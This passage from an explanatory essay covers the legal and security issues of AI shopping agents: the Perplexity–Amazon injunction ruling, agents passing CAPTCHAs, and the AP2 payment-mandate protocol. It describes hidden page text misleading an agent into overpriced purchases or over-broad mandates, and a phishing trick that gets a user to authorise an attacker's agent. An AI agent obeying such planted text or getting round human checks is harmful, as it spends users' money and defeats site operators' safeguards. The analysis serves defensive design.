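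Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. On this view, Nora may shop at Amazon with whatever software she chooses. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* mentions a brief that the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed against that reading.

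Amazon also has a reasonable case. It owns the servers, it made its wishes clear, and sites need some power to keep out hostile traffic. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that need but expects sites to claim more power than they should have. He also worries that people would have to check each site's rules before visiting it.

If agents signed their traffic, a shop could block one badly behaved agent without blocking the rest. But a large shop could also more easily exclude every agent that competes with its own, so agents have less reason to identify themselves unless shops give them something in return.

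### Passing a human check with permission

A similar disagreement arises when an agent reaches a CAPTCHA and Nora has told it to continue. The CAPTCHA may be there to stop bulk abuse, and one agent running one errand does no more harm than Nora would. She may also have poor eyesight or trouble using a mouse, and an agent could help her use a site she otherwise couldn't.

But Nora can't consent on the site's behalf. The site requires a human, and its operator can't tell her agent from a spammer's if both present themselves as people. If honest agents routinely pass human checks, site operators will have even less reason to trust the results.

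It would usually be better for the agent to identify itself and let the site choose what to do. AP2, for example, lets a shop return an error if it can't confirm that an order fits the mandate, and Nora can then come back to approve the finished order. A shop that wants agents' business has good reason to offer this option.

Some sites have a stronger reason to require a human. A concert venue might want each buyer to be present so that software doesn't buy all the tickets in the first second. An agent that passes the venue's human check defeats the check's purpose, even if Nora asked for only one ticket. The venue could instead admit agents and limit each verified customer to two tickets, but it would need a reliable way to recognise customers.

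### Who pays for a misled purchase?

AP2's signed records can show a card network what each party agreed to and checked, but the specification doesn't cover the rules for resolving disputes or who bears the loss.

If a payment provider approved a $900 charge despite Nora's $200 limit, the records would show that it failed to apply the limit, and there would be a strong argument for making the provider pay. It would be harder to decide who should pay if hidden text persuaded her agent to buy an overpriced but permitted pair of sneakers, because every check would pass and the shop could use Nora's own approval as evidence against a refund.

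Existing law doesn't give a clear answer either. US rules on debit payments generally protect customers from unauthorised transfers, but if Nora gives another person her card or login, that person's transfers normally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. It isn't clear how this applies to software. The Ninth Circuit's view that the agent is a tool comes from a different area of law, but similar reasoning could make the purchase Nora's own.

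The rules can also favour the customer. In 2021 the US consumer finance regulator advised that a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into sharing her login and then uses it to make the transfer. Someone who plants text to mislead Nora's agent is also committing fraud, but Nora gave the agent its authority willingly, and the agent, not the fraudster, made the payment.

A good argument for making the agent's developer pay is that the developer, unlike Nora, can repair the agent. The developer would reply that it doesn't control the pages the agent reads or choose Nora's limit, and that a customer who always gets a refund has less reason to set a low limit.

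A price limit makes this disagreement easier to manage, because insuring a loss of at most $200 is much easier than insuring everything in Nora's bank account. If one mandate in 1,000 led to a full $200 loss, the average cost would be 20 cents per mandate, which a developer or card network could cover with a small fee. That rate is invented, and nobody can set a sensible fee until there are real figures.

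### Approving the wrong agent

Signed delegation fixes several problems with borrowed codes. If an attacker intercepts Nora's mandate, he can't use it without her agent's private key, and even her agent can't use it at a shop she didn't approve. The agent also doesn't need her password, access to her mailbox or a session in which it can do everything she can.

This protection disappears if the bank or shop still lets an attacker log in as Nora with a password and a texted code. He can then ignore the mandates, just as he can avoid a passkey when a site accepts a weaker login method.

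The attacker can also trick Nora into signing a mandate for his own agent. Suppose a caller tells her that she is due a refund and must approve a request on her phone. The request comes from the attacker's agent, contains that agent's key, and allows it to spend $5,000 at a shop he controls. If Nora approves, her signature is genuine and the later checks pass. This attack is very close to device-code phishing.

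AP2 leaves the choice of which agents to trust mostly to other systems. If agent companies sign the mandates, a payment provider can reject companies it doesn't know. If Nora's wallet signs them, she can authorise many agents without each shop having to trust every developer. That helps new companies compete, but it also lets an attacker's agent ask for her approval.

An honest agent can also ask for too much, because it drafts the mandate. If hidden text misleads the agent before Nora approves, the request might allow $2,000 at any of 40 shops. The trusted surface will show the real terms, but Nora has to notice that they aren't what she asked for, and a list of 40 shops is harder to check than a two-digit number.

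AP2 recommends making autonomous mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and letting users see which ones are active. This helps if Nora realises her mistake in time, but an attacker may need only a minute to spend the money. Payment providers could also set a low default limit for new agents and make her wait a day before raising it. This would annoy people making large purchases, but it would reduce the loss even if Nora believed the caller.
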